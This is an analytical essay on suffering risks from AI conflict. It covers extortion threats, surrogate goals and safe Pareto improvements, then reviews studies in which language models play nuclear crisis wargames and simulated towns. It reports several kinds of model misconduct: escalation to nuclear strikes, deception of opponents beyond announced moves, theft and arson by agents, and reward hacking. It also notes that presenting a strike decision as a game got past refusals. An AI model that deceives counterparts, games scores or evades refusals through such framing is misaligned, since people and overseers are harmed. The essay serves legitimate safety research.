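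Unlike the other routes, punishment has suffering as its aim, so the suffering can continue long after the war is over. DiGiovanni notes that people commonly believe wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than deterrence or rehabilitation requires, and that hostility toward outsiders can strengthen this belief. A vengeful ruler could use an obedient AI to inflict such punishment, but an unaligned AI would inflict it only if training had made it spiteful.

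### Threats against someone who cares

Suppose one agent demands something worth g to its target and threatens to cause suffering if the target refuses. Let h be how much the target minds that suffering. If the target is certain the threat is real, it gives in when h is greater than g. If the target is indifferent to suffering, h is zero, so the target will not give up anything to prevent the suffering.

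Two AIs that are indifferent to suffering have no reason to threaten each other with it. Each would instead threaten what the other wants. Against an AI that calculates the digits of pi, for instance, the threat would be to destroy its computers. A threat of suffering makes sense only against an opponent that cares about suffering, such as humanity or a humane AI. An indifferent AI has an advantage over such an opponent because the opponent cannot threaten it with suffering in return.

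Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017), points out that an AI that has learned human preferences may attract threats to violate them as severely as possible, for example by killing people. The victims may belong to neither side. If an AI cares about the suffering of every sentient being, a threatener can create as many digital minds as its computing power allows and threaten to make them suffer. A target that does not believe digital minds can suffer would ignore this threat, though it might still give in to a threat against people.

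### Why a threat might be carried out

Once the target has refused, carrying out the threat uses resources and gains nothing directly. A rational threatener will do it only if it has committed itself in advance or wants to influence others. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, the effects on others can be a reason for or against carrying out the threat. Making threats shows that an agent is willing to be very uncooperative, so it may lose future cooperation and trade. But an agent that expects to make many threats may carry one out so that others believe its other threats.

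Private information can make it worthwhile to risk a refusal. Suppose the threatener has bound itself to carry out its threat, which would cost it k. It does not know h, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and H. The target refuses if h is below g, so the probability of refusal is g/H. The threatener can expect

g(1 − g/H) − kg/H.

Its best demand is g = (H − k)/2, and the probability that it has to carry out the threat is then

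(1 − k/H)/2.

With H = 100 and k = 20, the threatener demands 40, carries out the threat 40 per cent of the time and gains 16 on average. Suppose another threatener minds the suffering it would cause, which raises k to 60. It demands 20, carries out the threat 20 per cent of the time and gains only 4 on average. If k were 100 or more, it would make no threat at all. Indifference to suffering therefore makes threats more profitable and more likely to end in harm, although the size of the effect again depends on arbitrary numbers.

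The target can also commit in advance to never giving in. A rational agent would not threaten a target that it knew had done this. But as in a commitment race, both sides may commit before either learns what the other has done, and the threat is then carried out even though both regret it. Baumann adds that threateners might punish targets for adopting a policy of refusal, to discourage others from doing the same. They would aim the punishment at what the target really values.

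### Surrogate goals

One can try to make threats harmless if carried out, instead of trying to prevent them. Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann introduced the term "surrogate goals" the next year, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. A surrogate goal is an extra goal, harmless to its owner, that attracts threats that would otherwise target something the owner values.

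Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, explain the idea with a business dispute. Bob lets an AI agent make decisions for his business. Alice tells the agent that unless Bob leaves the local market, she will spend $100 on negative advertisements about him. If Bob had already made his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the advertisements, she could threaten to burn the money instead. The agent would give in as often as before, so she would lose nothing by switching. If it refused and she carried out her threat, burning the money would not hurt Bob's business.

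Suppose that leaving the market would cost Bob $200 and earn Alice $150, that the advertisements would do $300 of damage, and that the agent gives in 70 per cent of the time.

| | Alice threatens to run advertisements | Alice threatens to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice's average result** | 0.7 × 150 − 0.3 × 100 = 75 | 0.7 × 150 − 0.3 × 100 = 75 |
| **Bob's average result** | −0.7 × 200 − 0.3 × 300 = −230 | −0.7 × 200 = −140 |

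The surrogate goal removes the damage from threats that Alice carries out, but it does not stop extortion, because Bob still loses his market as often as before. If the threat is to cause suffering, that damage matters most. For example, a humane AI could object as much to a rival running meaningless calculations on a billion processors as to the rival running suffering minds on them. The meaningless calculations would use up the same resources, but nobody would suffer.

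Surrogate goals can work even if the threatening AI has no goodwill toward its victim, because an indifferent AI has no reason to object to a harmless threat that works equally well. A spiteful AI would object because it would lose the satisfaction of hurting its victim. Surrogate goals are therefore better protection against the indifferent, unaligned AI that Bostrom describes than against one that has learned to want revenge.

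### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal and the renegotiation clause in the meeting example are both safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to how agents bargain that leave none of them worse off, however they would have bargained otherwise. "Safe" means that the agents can agree to the change without predicting who would have won.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) applies the idea to a war. Two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each leaves the decision to a commission, which can either send the army to claim the desert or let the other country have it. If both send armies, they fight a devastating war.

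The two parliaments could instead tell their commissions to claim the desert, if they want it, by sending only the country's leader and not the army, and to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were as bad as a war. Each commission would then judge the stakes to be the same as before, so it should claim the desert in exactly the cases in which it would have sent the army. But if both claim it, no war follows. Each country must make its instruction conditional on the other giving the same one, or it could find itself unarmed against an invading army.

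The argument assumes that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is more doubtful, because a commission that knows a clash is harmless might claim the desert more often. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of an AI that demands 60 per cent of a resource whether or not its rival accepts a safe Pareto improvement. The AI may still gain an unfair advantage, because it might have demanded only 50 per cent if it had known from the start that the rival would not accept.

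The organisation mentions single combat as a historical precedent. It also suggests that AIs could simulate a war and honour the result instead of fighting a real one. This helps prevent suffering only if the simulation contains no minds that suffer.

### Why threats might still target what matters

Bob's surrogate goal works only if Alice prefers to threaten it. If the agent cares equally about both threats, Alice might choose either, so the agent must care slightly more about the burned money. Baumann explains in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that even this may not be enough if Alice has private information. If she can get the same advertisements for $80, for example, she would threaten to run them because that costs less than burning $100.

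Bob could make his agent react just as strongly to a smaller fire, but this would make it cheaper to threaten him. A model in *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) allows one to calculate the loss. Let T be the damage a threat would do to the target, C its cost to the threatener, and α, between 0 and 1, how credible it is. If the two sides agree on the payment R that maximises the product of their gains,

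(αT − R)(αC + R),

the target pays R = α(T − C)/2. With α = 1, T = 300 and C = 100, Bob pays $100. If C falls to 80, he pays $110. He has to decide how much of this to accept without knowing what the advertisements would really cost Alice.

The threatener must also believe that the agent cares about burned money. People usually judge what an agent values from what it does, but a good surrogate goal should not affect behaviour when there is no threat. Bob does not want his agent spending his money to stop strangers from burning theirs. The less the goal interferes with the agent's other work, the less evidence there is that the goal is real. Inspecting an AI's goals directly would avoid this problem, but nobody can yet do so reliably.

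Surrogate goals may also work less well when several agents care about the same outcome, a problem that is especially serious for threats of suffering. Baumann illustrates it with a family. If Alice's relatives do not want her to die, a threat to kill her puts pressure on all of them. If each relative adopts a different surrogate goal, a threat against one of those goals puts pressure on only one person, so the threatener may prefer to threaten Alice's life. Many humane AIs would care about the same suffering, so a threat to cause it could also put pressure on all of them at once. They would need surrogate goals that overlapped in the same way, and Baumann does not know how they would coordinate on them.

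The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea and objected that such an agent would want to change itself. Once it truly cared about its surrogate goal, it would have a reason to delete that goal or protect it with another surrogate. Baumann replies that the agent could also care about keeping its goals unchanged. Alternatively, it could follow a decision theory that selects the best overall policy in advance, and so take the harmless threats seriously without having to change its goals.

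The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks surrogate goals may work only if an AI adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. Ordinary safety rules could prevent an AI from adopting them. For example, if a developer forbids its AI to change its goals without human approval, and a war then kills all the humans, nobody is left to approve a surrogate goal.

### Agreements that others can check

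In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, by Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), the two sides choose their moves on paper and then carry out whatever they agreed in advance for that pair of moves. Others can check afterwards whether they did, so nobody needs to look inside an agent's mind. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, by Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), adds payments between the two sides, with a version of Chicken as its main example.

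| Moves on paper | Payoffs without the agreement | Payoffs with the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| A dares, B swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| A swerves, B dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The extra value comes from a further option that B would never choose without the agreement, which is to concede completely. This gives A 8 and B nothing. The total is larger than that in any row of the middle column, so A can compensate B and still do well. For example, if A writes "dare" and B writes "swerve", B concedes and A pays B 3.

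If both write "dare", they draw lots, and the clash happens with a probability of 5/12. They cannot cancel the clash entirely, because daring would then be less risky and both would do it more often. The agreement changes every payoff to half the original plus 2.5, which raises some payoffs, lowers none, and keeps each side's incentives for choosing between the moves the same.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several such schemes on randomly generated games, 50,000 for each size from three to nine options per player. Payments made safe Pareto improvements much more common and more valuable, but tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to use, since payments can shift gains from one side to the other. Because the games were random and not drawn from real conflicts, the results are little evidence of how often AIs at war could use such a scheme.

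Enforcement is the greater obstacle. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that courts or concern for reputation could make the promises credible. But as Salib and Goldstein observed about peace treaties, there may be no court left to punish an AI that breaks its promise and wins.

### Tests on language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tried to give language models the surrogate goal from Bob's example. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help, each with an ordinary threat, an equally expensive threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as one to spend the money on pineapple pizzas. They measured how often a model gave in to each kind of threat. A successful method would make the model give in to money-burning threats as often as it originally gave in to ordinary ones.

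Simply instructing the models to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 produced the closest match, and a procedure with three separate prompts did nearly as well. In that procedure, the model first checked whether a scenario contained a threat to burn money, then rewrote that threat as an ordinary one, and finally responded to the rewritten version. It did not see the original threat in the last step, so it could not dismiss the threat as harmless.

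The three-step procedure also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed behaviour by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, while fine-tuning changed it by about 9.

These results show that developers can make a model treat two kinds of threat alike, but they don't show that surrogate goals would deflect real threats. No threatener in the experiment chose which threat to make or had to decide whether the model's new goal was genuine. The models, which date from 2023 and 2024, could only give in or refuse, and each harmless threat had an obvious harmful equivalent. In preliminary tests, some models never gave in to threats, while others often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore had to add instructions before they could test the methods.

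Newer models may handle the scenarios better, but the Center on Long-Term Risk reported in April 2026 that the models it had tried were mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with substantial background material. This was an informal impression, and the organisation plans systematic tests.

### Near misses

An AI can also cause suffering because its developers almost succeeded in aligning it. Suppose an AI's goal includes a weight w on the amount of suffering in the world, where w is zero for an indifferent AI and negative for one that tries to prevent suffering. If an error reverses the sign of w, the indifferent AI does not change, but the other now tries to create as much suffering as it can. An AI with the right sign might still have a mistaken idea of happiness and fill the world with minds that are not happy.

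DiGiovanni recounts that in 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly, but a bug made it learn to produce as much of that text as possible. The error was harmless, but it shows that a single mistake in training can make a system pursue what people want least. It is weak evidence about a powerful AI today, since its developers would have many chances to notice that it was doing the opposite of what they wanted. They would find it harder to detect that a system had learned a subtly wrong idea of happiness.

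The most dangerous threats in a conflict would come from an AI that wanted to increase suffering. It might gain by carrying out its threats, so it would have little reason to accept a concession or a harmless substitute.

Baumann suggests that a surrogate goal could also protect against a reversed sign. If a platinum sphere of a certain size were the worst outcome under an AI's goals, an AI with those goals reversed would try to make the sphere. But one sphere would take few resources, and the AI could use the rest to cause suffering, so the surrogate would have to be something that could absorb nearly all of its resources. A proposal by the researcher Stuart Armstrong avoids this problem by giving one excellent outcome a value of 1, another excellent outcome a value of −1 and everything else 0. Under certain assumptions about which outcomes the AI can bring about, the result is good whether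 it maximises or minimises this score. However, specifying two excellent outcomes is a large part of what makes alignment hard.

### Extinction compared with prolonged suffering

DiGiovanni considers the worst s-risks much less likely than human extinction. There is no direct evidence of such events, and most intelligent agents have reasons to shape the future around goals other than suffering. Mass suffering caused by a threat also requires more conditions than extinction does. One indifferent AI strong enough to win could cause extinction alone. For a threat to cause mass suffering, the AI must face an opponent that cares about suffering and has something worth extorting, the opponent must refuse, and the AI must carry out the threat.

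One reply is that an agent can cause suffering without wanting it. DiGiovanni's main example is factory farming, where the suffering is a by-product of producing cheap food. Technology made this possible, and more powerful technology could allow indifferent agents to do much greater harm. This reasonably answers the point about motives, but factory farming is much better evidence that AIs might mistreat digital workers than that they would carry out threats in a war.

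Another reply is that s-risks could matter more than their probability suggests because they involve so much suffering. If an event is a hundred times less likely than another but involves ten thousand times as much suffering, it accounts for a hundred times as much expected suffering. Both ratios are guesses, though, and the comparison leaves out whatever good a surviving humanity might achieve, which many people would count as the main loss from extinction.

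DiGiovanni compares the two risks without putting a number on either. Redwood Research roughly estimates a 25 per cent chance of extinction if misaligned AIs take over. The other 75 per cent includes futures in which the AIs leave people in peace or look after them, so it is not an estimate of the chance of prolonged suffering.

Multiplying guessed probabilities can give almost any result. Suppose mass suffering from a carried-out threat requires five conditions. If each has an even chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the overall probability is about 3 per cent. If each has a one-in-ten chance, it is one in 100,000, more than 3,000 times lower. Nobody has observed a conflict between powerful AIs that could show which estimate is closer. Other routes to mass suffering would raise either estimate, and overlooked conditions would lower it.

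## Experiments with language models in simulated military crises

Researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries and recorded what they did in a crisis. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Schneider and colleagues (2024) had AI agents play rival nations in a wargame, a simulated conflict like those armed forces use for training and analysis. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. The agents tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

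In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed with the scenario. The later studies described below have no human players, so they show how models differ from each other but not whether people would have done better.

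### Payne's nuclear crisis games

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of two nuclear powers, Alpha and Beta. Alpha had more nuclear warheads and Beta had the larger army. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

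On each turn, both leaders move at the same time. A leader first assesses the situation and predicts the opponent's next move. It then announces what it intends to do and privately chooses what it will really do. The models choose from 30 options, which are described without numbers. Eight are concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one is a return to the positions held before the crisis. The other 21 rise from diplomatic protest through conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. A nuclear-level move can be as mild as announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. When a leader chooses one, the program has a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with a more extreme move. Only that leader learns that the change was an accident.

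In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning a strike on a military target. In 76 per cent, at least one side reached the level of strategic threats, such as a threat to destroy major cities. The next table gives the share of games in which each model reached or passed each level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threat | All-out nuclear war |
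|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which it was told that the side that struck first would probably survive and the side that hesitated faced annihilation. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 chose more limited actions, a final warning in one and a series of tactical strikes in the other, and accidents turned both into all-out attacks.

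The 95 per cent figure probably overstates how often the models used nuclear weapons. It counts every game in which either side made at least one move at or above the level of a tactical strike, although two of the higher options are threats, not attacks. It also appears to include accidents. According to the paper's appendix, the models chose a move at or above the tactical level in 28 of the 616 choices they made before the last turn of a game, a rate below 5 per cent.

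These moves made the opponent back down in only 4 of 28 cases (14 per cent) according to the appendix, or 18 per cent according to the main text. Of 285 explicit conditional threats, 27 per cent preceded a less aggressive move by the opponent.

Models sometimes reduced the violence, but none ever chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing badly. The mildest move any model made was to return to its starting positions, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of all choices. Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to capitulate, or that models may treat any concession as ruinous for their reputation.

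The models also misled each other. Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time when its moves stayed at a low level, but at higher levels it went beyond its announcement in 60 to 70 per cent of cases. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, and no model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, even though it was prompted to consider doing so. Opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression. An explanation might not have helped, because a leader who had escalated on purpose could have said the same thing. Jacobs's press article *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* makes a similar mistake by describing the accidents as the models' own choices.

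### The effect of deadlines

Nine of the games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline after 12 to 20 turns. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models but only two of six with a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games and won six of eight with a deadline. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical nuclear level in 17 per cent of open-ended games and in every deadline game.

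In one deadline game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns and then launched nuclear strikes on the nineteenth, just after Gemini had predicted that it would stay below the nuclear threshold. GPT-5.2's private rationale in another game helps explain the change. It was losing on the last turn of a winner-take-all game, and it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was certain defeat. A player in that position gains nothing by holding back, so any gamble with some chance of success is better. As in Goldstein's account of shifting power, the danger comes from a side that expects to be worse off if it waits.

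The deadline may not be the whole explanation, because Payne used different scenarios for the two kinds of game. In one of the deadline scenarios, he told the leaders that defeat would end their government and that they had to consider "all options". Payne accepts that the design cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of such wording.

### What the rules rewarded

Payne's games measure success by territory. On each turn, the side that makes the more aggressive move takes territory from the other, roughly in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a large enough lead wins the game. Fighting wears down both sides' forces but destroys no territory, and the number of people killed does not affect the score.

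Because war in the game destroys none of the territory at stake, there is no bargaining range, or set of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. A player who concedes loses territory and gets nothing in return. An agent that wanted only to win would never concede, so the absence of concessions probably reflects the rules at least as much as the models. The threats may have failed for a similar reason, since a leader who loses no points when its cities are destroyed has little reason to give in to protect them.

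But the rules did not force the models to use nuclear weapons. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, the game ran for all 40 turns and neither side went further than saying that nuclear weapons were under consideration. In the same scenario, the game between Claude and Gemini reached strategic threats and ended after 16 turns. Gemini threatened to destroy population centres. GPT-5.2 tried to avoid them and limit its strikes to military targets even when it escalated, although this earned it no points.

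### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models on single decisions instead of whole games. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 on escalation in a crisis and 25 each on arms control, stopping another country's nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons. The researchers put different real countries into the scenarios and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

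The model acts as an adviser and picks one option from a randomly ordered list. For escalation, the options are no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, and the threat or use of nuclear force. There are no correct answers. The main measure is the share of answers that recommend threatening or using nuclear force, averaged so that every scenario counts equally.

This share ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE 4.5, made by the Chinese company Baidu, to 23 per cent for GLM-4.7, made by Zhipu AI. A model that picked at random would score 40 per cent. Almost all of these answers were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it also recommended no escalation more often than any other model, at 58 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use.

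These results look very different from Payne's, partly because each of Payne's games involved many choices. The games lasted almost 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 choices per game. If each choice had a 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, nearly half of all games would include one. Other differences between the studies may explain the rest of the gap. Payne's models faced an opponent who could also escalate, and they won by outdoing that opponent. The models were also mostly different, as only GPT-5.2 appears in both studies.

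The fixed list of options may make models look less cooperative than they are. In the arms control scenarios, GLM and Gemini refused to cooperate about 70 per cent of the time. Jensen and colleagues then added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts and asked models that chose it what they would do instead. The models chose it in 14 of 24 arms control answers, and proposed cooperation with conditions in all 14. Payne's list also lacked a deal in which both sides give something up, though it included a ceasefire proposal.

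The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, the models chose a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea, compared with 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in strategy between countries.

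Added pressure had less effect. Jensen and colleagues inserted two sentences, one describing the situation as a threat to the country's survival and one raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. The nuclear share rose significantly for only three of the eight models: DeepSeek-V3.2 (by 8.3 percentage points), GPT-5.2 (4.2) and GLM (4.1). The benchmark did not test deadlines, but GPT-5.2 changed far more in Payne's games with deadlines, so alarming language alone is unlikely to explain that larger change.

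### A strike on a defenceless opponent

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) reduced the problem to one decision. Two sides, Alpha and Beta, have competed for a resource for nine rounds, and a model must advise Alpha on the tenth and last. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons. If it launches them, it destroys Beta and wins at once, and Beta cannot retaliate. In one version, Alpha is losing and can win only by launching. In another, the two sides are level. In the third, Alpha is far ahead and will win without launching.

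GPT-5.2 launched a strike in every run with an English prompt, whether it was losing, level with the other side, or sure to win without a strike. Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90 per cent of runs when it was losing but never in the other two situations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 97 per cent of runs when it was losing, 93 per cent when the sides were level, and 40 per cent when it was sure to win without a strike.

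With this test, three studies have measured GPT-5.2's behaviour, and Payne's did so under two conditions.

| Test | Situation | GPT-5.2's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, open-ended | Leads a country for up to 40 turns | Reached the tactical nuclear level in 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Leads a country for 12 to 20 turns | Reached the tactical nuclear level in 100% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Advises a real country on one decision | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
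| Touchent | Advises a country that can win at no risk by launching | Launched in 100% of English runs |

The percentages measure different things and are not directly comparable, but they vary so widely that none of them represents the model's general willingness to use nuclear weapons. Any such figure needs a description of the test that produced it.

Touchent's prompt stated that Alpha's leaders expected it to win, and did not mention civilians, ethics or suffering. Some models brought up the victims anyway, more often in some languages than in others. When victory was certain without a strike, Claude Sonnet still launched one in 40 per cent of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese prompt. In a follow-up, the prompt was always in English but specified the language for reasoning. Claude Sonnet launched a strike in 93 per cent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37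 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese.

Claude Sonnet had 30 English runs in the main experiment in which a strike was unnecessary. It launched in one of the 13 runs in which it used moral language and in 11 of the 17 in which it didn't. This is the closest any of these studies comes to supporting the claim about indifference. But the moral reasoning may not have caused the choice. A model already inclined to hold back could have used moral language to justify doing so, and Touchent does not claim to have shown causation.

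The study also provides direct evidence that presenting a decision as a game affects how models respond. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game. All nine models then gave an answer. The high launch rates may therefore partly reflect the fact that nobody dies in a game. Somebody could also present a real decision as a game to get past a model's refusal.

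### Competing explanations for the escalation

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), Panda and Reddie, specialists in nuclear policy and wargaming, attribute the escalation to the models' training data. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing they would, while their private doubts rarely become training data. Touchent's language results fit this explanation, since Japanese has a large vocabulary for what the atomic bombs did to people and things. But Touchent, like Panda and Reddie, could not examine the training data.

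League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that AI players escalate because of the objectives the games give them. At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, they ran a wargame in which AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves in their own words. They avoided war both before and after one side, Red, received tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then gave Red the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

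This result bears on unaligned AI more than any other in these studies. People worry that such an AI would pursue its own goal regardless of what others wanted, and Red behaved peacefully until it had a goal of that kind. However, the evidence is thin. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they stress that they cannot tell which feature of their game explains the difference from Payne's results. Red also got its objective from a human, so if a fixed goal causes escalation, an aligned AI whose government told it to win a dispute would escalate too.

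Payne uses the models' training mainly to explain restraint. Developers use human ratings to train models to be helpful and harmless, and Payne suspects that this taught GPT-5.2 to avoid escalation unless the pressure became very high. If that is right, it supports the central comparison in DiGiovanni's claim, because an AI without such training would be more willing to fight. But Payne cannot see how OpenAI trained the model. Anthropic and Google also train their models to be harmless assistants, and those models escalated more readily in the open-ended games.

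### What the games can reveal about motives

The models in these experiments played national leaders, and Payne gave each leader a personality. He described Beta's leader as unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take risks. When Gemini played Beta, it wrote that its "reputation for unpredictability" was a tool, so its aggression may have come from playing the role well. In the scenarios about a rising power, Claude reasoned that it had to act before its chance disappeared, but it was quoting a statement in its instructions that the opportunity might not come again. Payne replies that every model played both countries and kept its own style in each. This consistency is good evidence that the models differ from one another, but it doesn't show that any of them shares the goals of the leader it played.

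An AI that escalates because it was instructed to win may be doing what its overseers asked. Payne, Jensen and colleagues, and Touchent used commercial assistants, which their developers had trained to be safe, in situations where aggression was a way to follow instructions. They did not set out to test unaligned models. The games may therefore be better evidence about aligned AIs serving aggressive governments than about AIs with goals of their own.

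The games also can't show whether models are indifferent to suffering or just know that the suffering isn't real. Payne wrote in *Shall we play a game?* (2026) that the models showed little horror at the prospect of all-out nuclear war, even though he had reminded them of its effects. Tong Zhao of Princeton University suggested, in the article by Jacobs, that AI models "may not understand 'stakes' as humans perceive them". That may be true, but the games had no real stakes, and people who play wargames also launch weapons that they would never use in real life.

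Spite is an even weaker explanation. A spiteful agent would give up something to hurt its opponent, but in Payne's games escalation was the way to win. In Touchent's test, launching carried no penalty and removed any doubt about the result, so an indifferent agent would launch too. A preference for war itself should also produce consistent choices, but the same models gave different answers to the same question and changed their choices with the language, the country and the rules.

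The experiments show that a model's restraint in one setting is a poor guide to its restraint in another. GPT-5.2 was the most restrained of the three models in open-ended games, but it reached the nuclear level in every game with a deadline. Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that wargames are useful for exposing failures in models that influence decisions, but that a model's performance in them does not establish that it is safe to use. GPT-5.2 illustrates this, since testing it only in open-ended games would have missed its escalation under deadlines. Developers have since released more capable models, so the exact rates are out of date, but models still need testing under several kinds of pressure.

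### An experiment closer to the claim

League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs of a single scenario with one fixed version of one model. Players would differ in whether they choose moves from a list or describe their own, and in whether they set their own goals or receive them. The experiment would be cheap and could show whether goals cause the escalation. To test whether indifference to suffering makes an AI more willing to fight, the game would also need to give players something to lose from war and include victims whose number the researchers could vary.

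Researchers could have the model play the side that makes the single demand in the earlier example, and subtract points for the suffering a war would cause. With the numbers used before, theory predicts war in 37.5 per cent of games if the penalty is zero, 25 per cent if it is 0.1, and 12.5 per cent if it is 0.2. By the usual statistical standards, about 45 games per condition would be enough to detect the difference between the highest and lowest rates four times out of five. Distinguishing the highest rate from the middle one would take about 210 games per condition, compared with 21 games in Payne's whole tournament.

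A result like this would show only that the model follows its score. To find out what the model itself cares about, researchers could keep the scoring the same and change only the number of people a war would hurt. If the model made the same demand whether a war would hurt ten people or ten million, it would be behaving as an indifferent AI would. To test for spite, researchers could also let the model give up points either to spare civilians or to harm them. A model that cared about the civilians would give up points only to spare them, a spiteful one would give up points to harm them, and an indifferent one would keep its points.

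The claim also compares unaligned AIs with aligned ones, so the experiment needs both. Researchers could run the same games with an ordinary assistant and with models deliberately trained to pursue an unintended goal, such as the Claude model that learned to seek high scores by cheating. If the second group fought more often, that would be the first direct evidence to support the "especially" in DiGiovanni's sentence. It would only be evidence about those goals, though, and an AI that became unaligned by accident might have very different ones.

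The hardest part of such an experiment would be convincing the model that the victims are real. Researchers could compare runs in which they tell the model it is playing a game with runs in which they tell it a government will act on its advice. But a capable model might recognise the second story as a test, and any restraint it then showed might be a response to being tested.

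## Simulated societies, coercion tests and reported incidents

The nuclear crisis games put models in charge of countries that were already rivals, so the games are weak evidence about whether an AI would start a conflict without being given an enemy. Other researchers have placed agents together in a simulated town or tested how a model responds to information that another model will soon replace it. Records of what agents have done to real people and computer systems are also growing.

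### Five towns with the same rules

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) set up five simulated towns, each run by ten AI agents for 15 days. The towns had the same map, rules, roles and starting resources. In four of them, all ten agents used the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini). The fifth town had a mixture of all four models.

The agents have to compete to survive, though they have no war to fight. Each agent constantly loses energy and dies if it runs out. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three and can get more by convincing the others that its work deserves a grant, or by stealing them. The agents can also pass laws by a 70 per cent vote, and can vote to remove an agent.

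Akkil and colleagues counted a crime each time an agent punched another agent, stole credits or set fire to a building. They did not count failed attempts or lies. The crime totals below come from Emergence AI's summary of the study, *EMERGENCE WORLD*.

| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all died within 7 days) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (all died in about 4 days) |
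| Mixed | 352 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |

Deaths are a poor measure of violence here, because an agent could die only by running out of energy or losing a vote. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crime but died out because they neglected to look after themselves, while the Gemini agents committed the most crimes and all survived. Theft may have hastened some deaths in the Grok town, since credits buy energy. The Gemini agents committed more crimes in total than the Grok agents mostly because they survived longer. Both towns had about 46 crimes a day, but the Gemini town's continued for 15 days.

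The instructions made violence easy to think of. They listed influence among an agent's needs and named punching and intimidation as ways to gain it, but also classed physical violence as a crime. One role called on its agent to "manufacture productive conflict", and the description of arson mentioned revenge and chaos. Akkil and colleagues included the criminal options to create moral dilemmas. But the Claude agents had the same instructions and committed no crimes, so the instructions can't fully explain the crimes.

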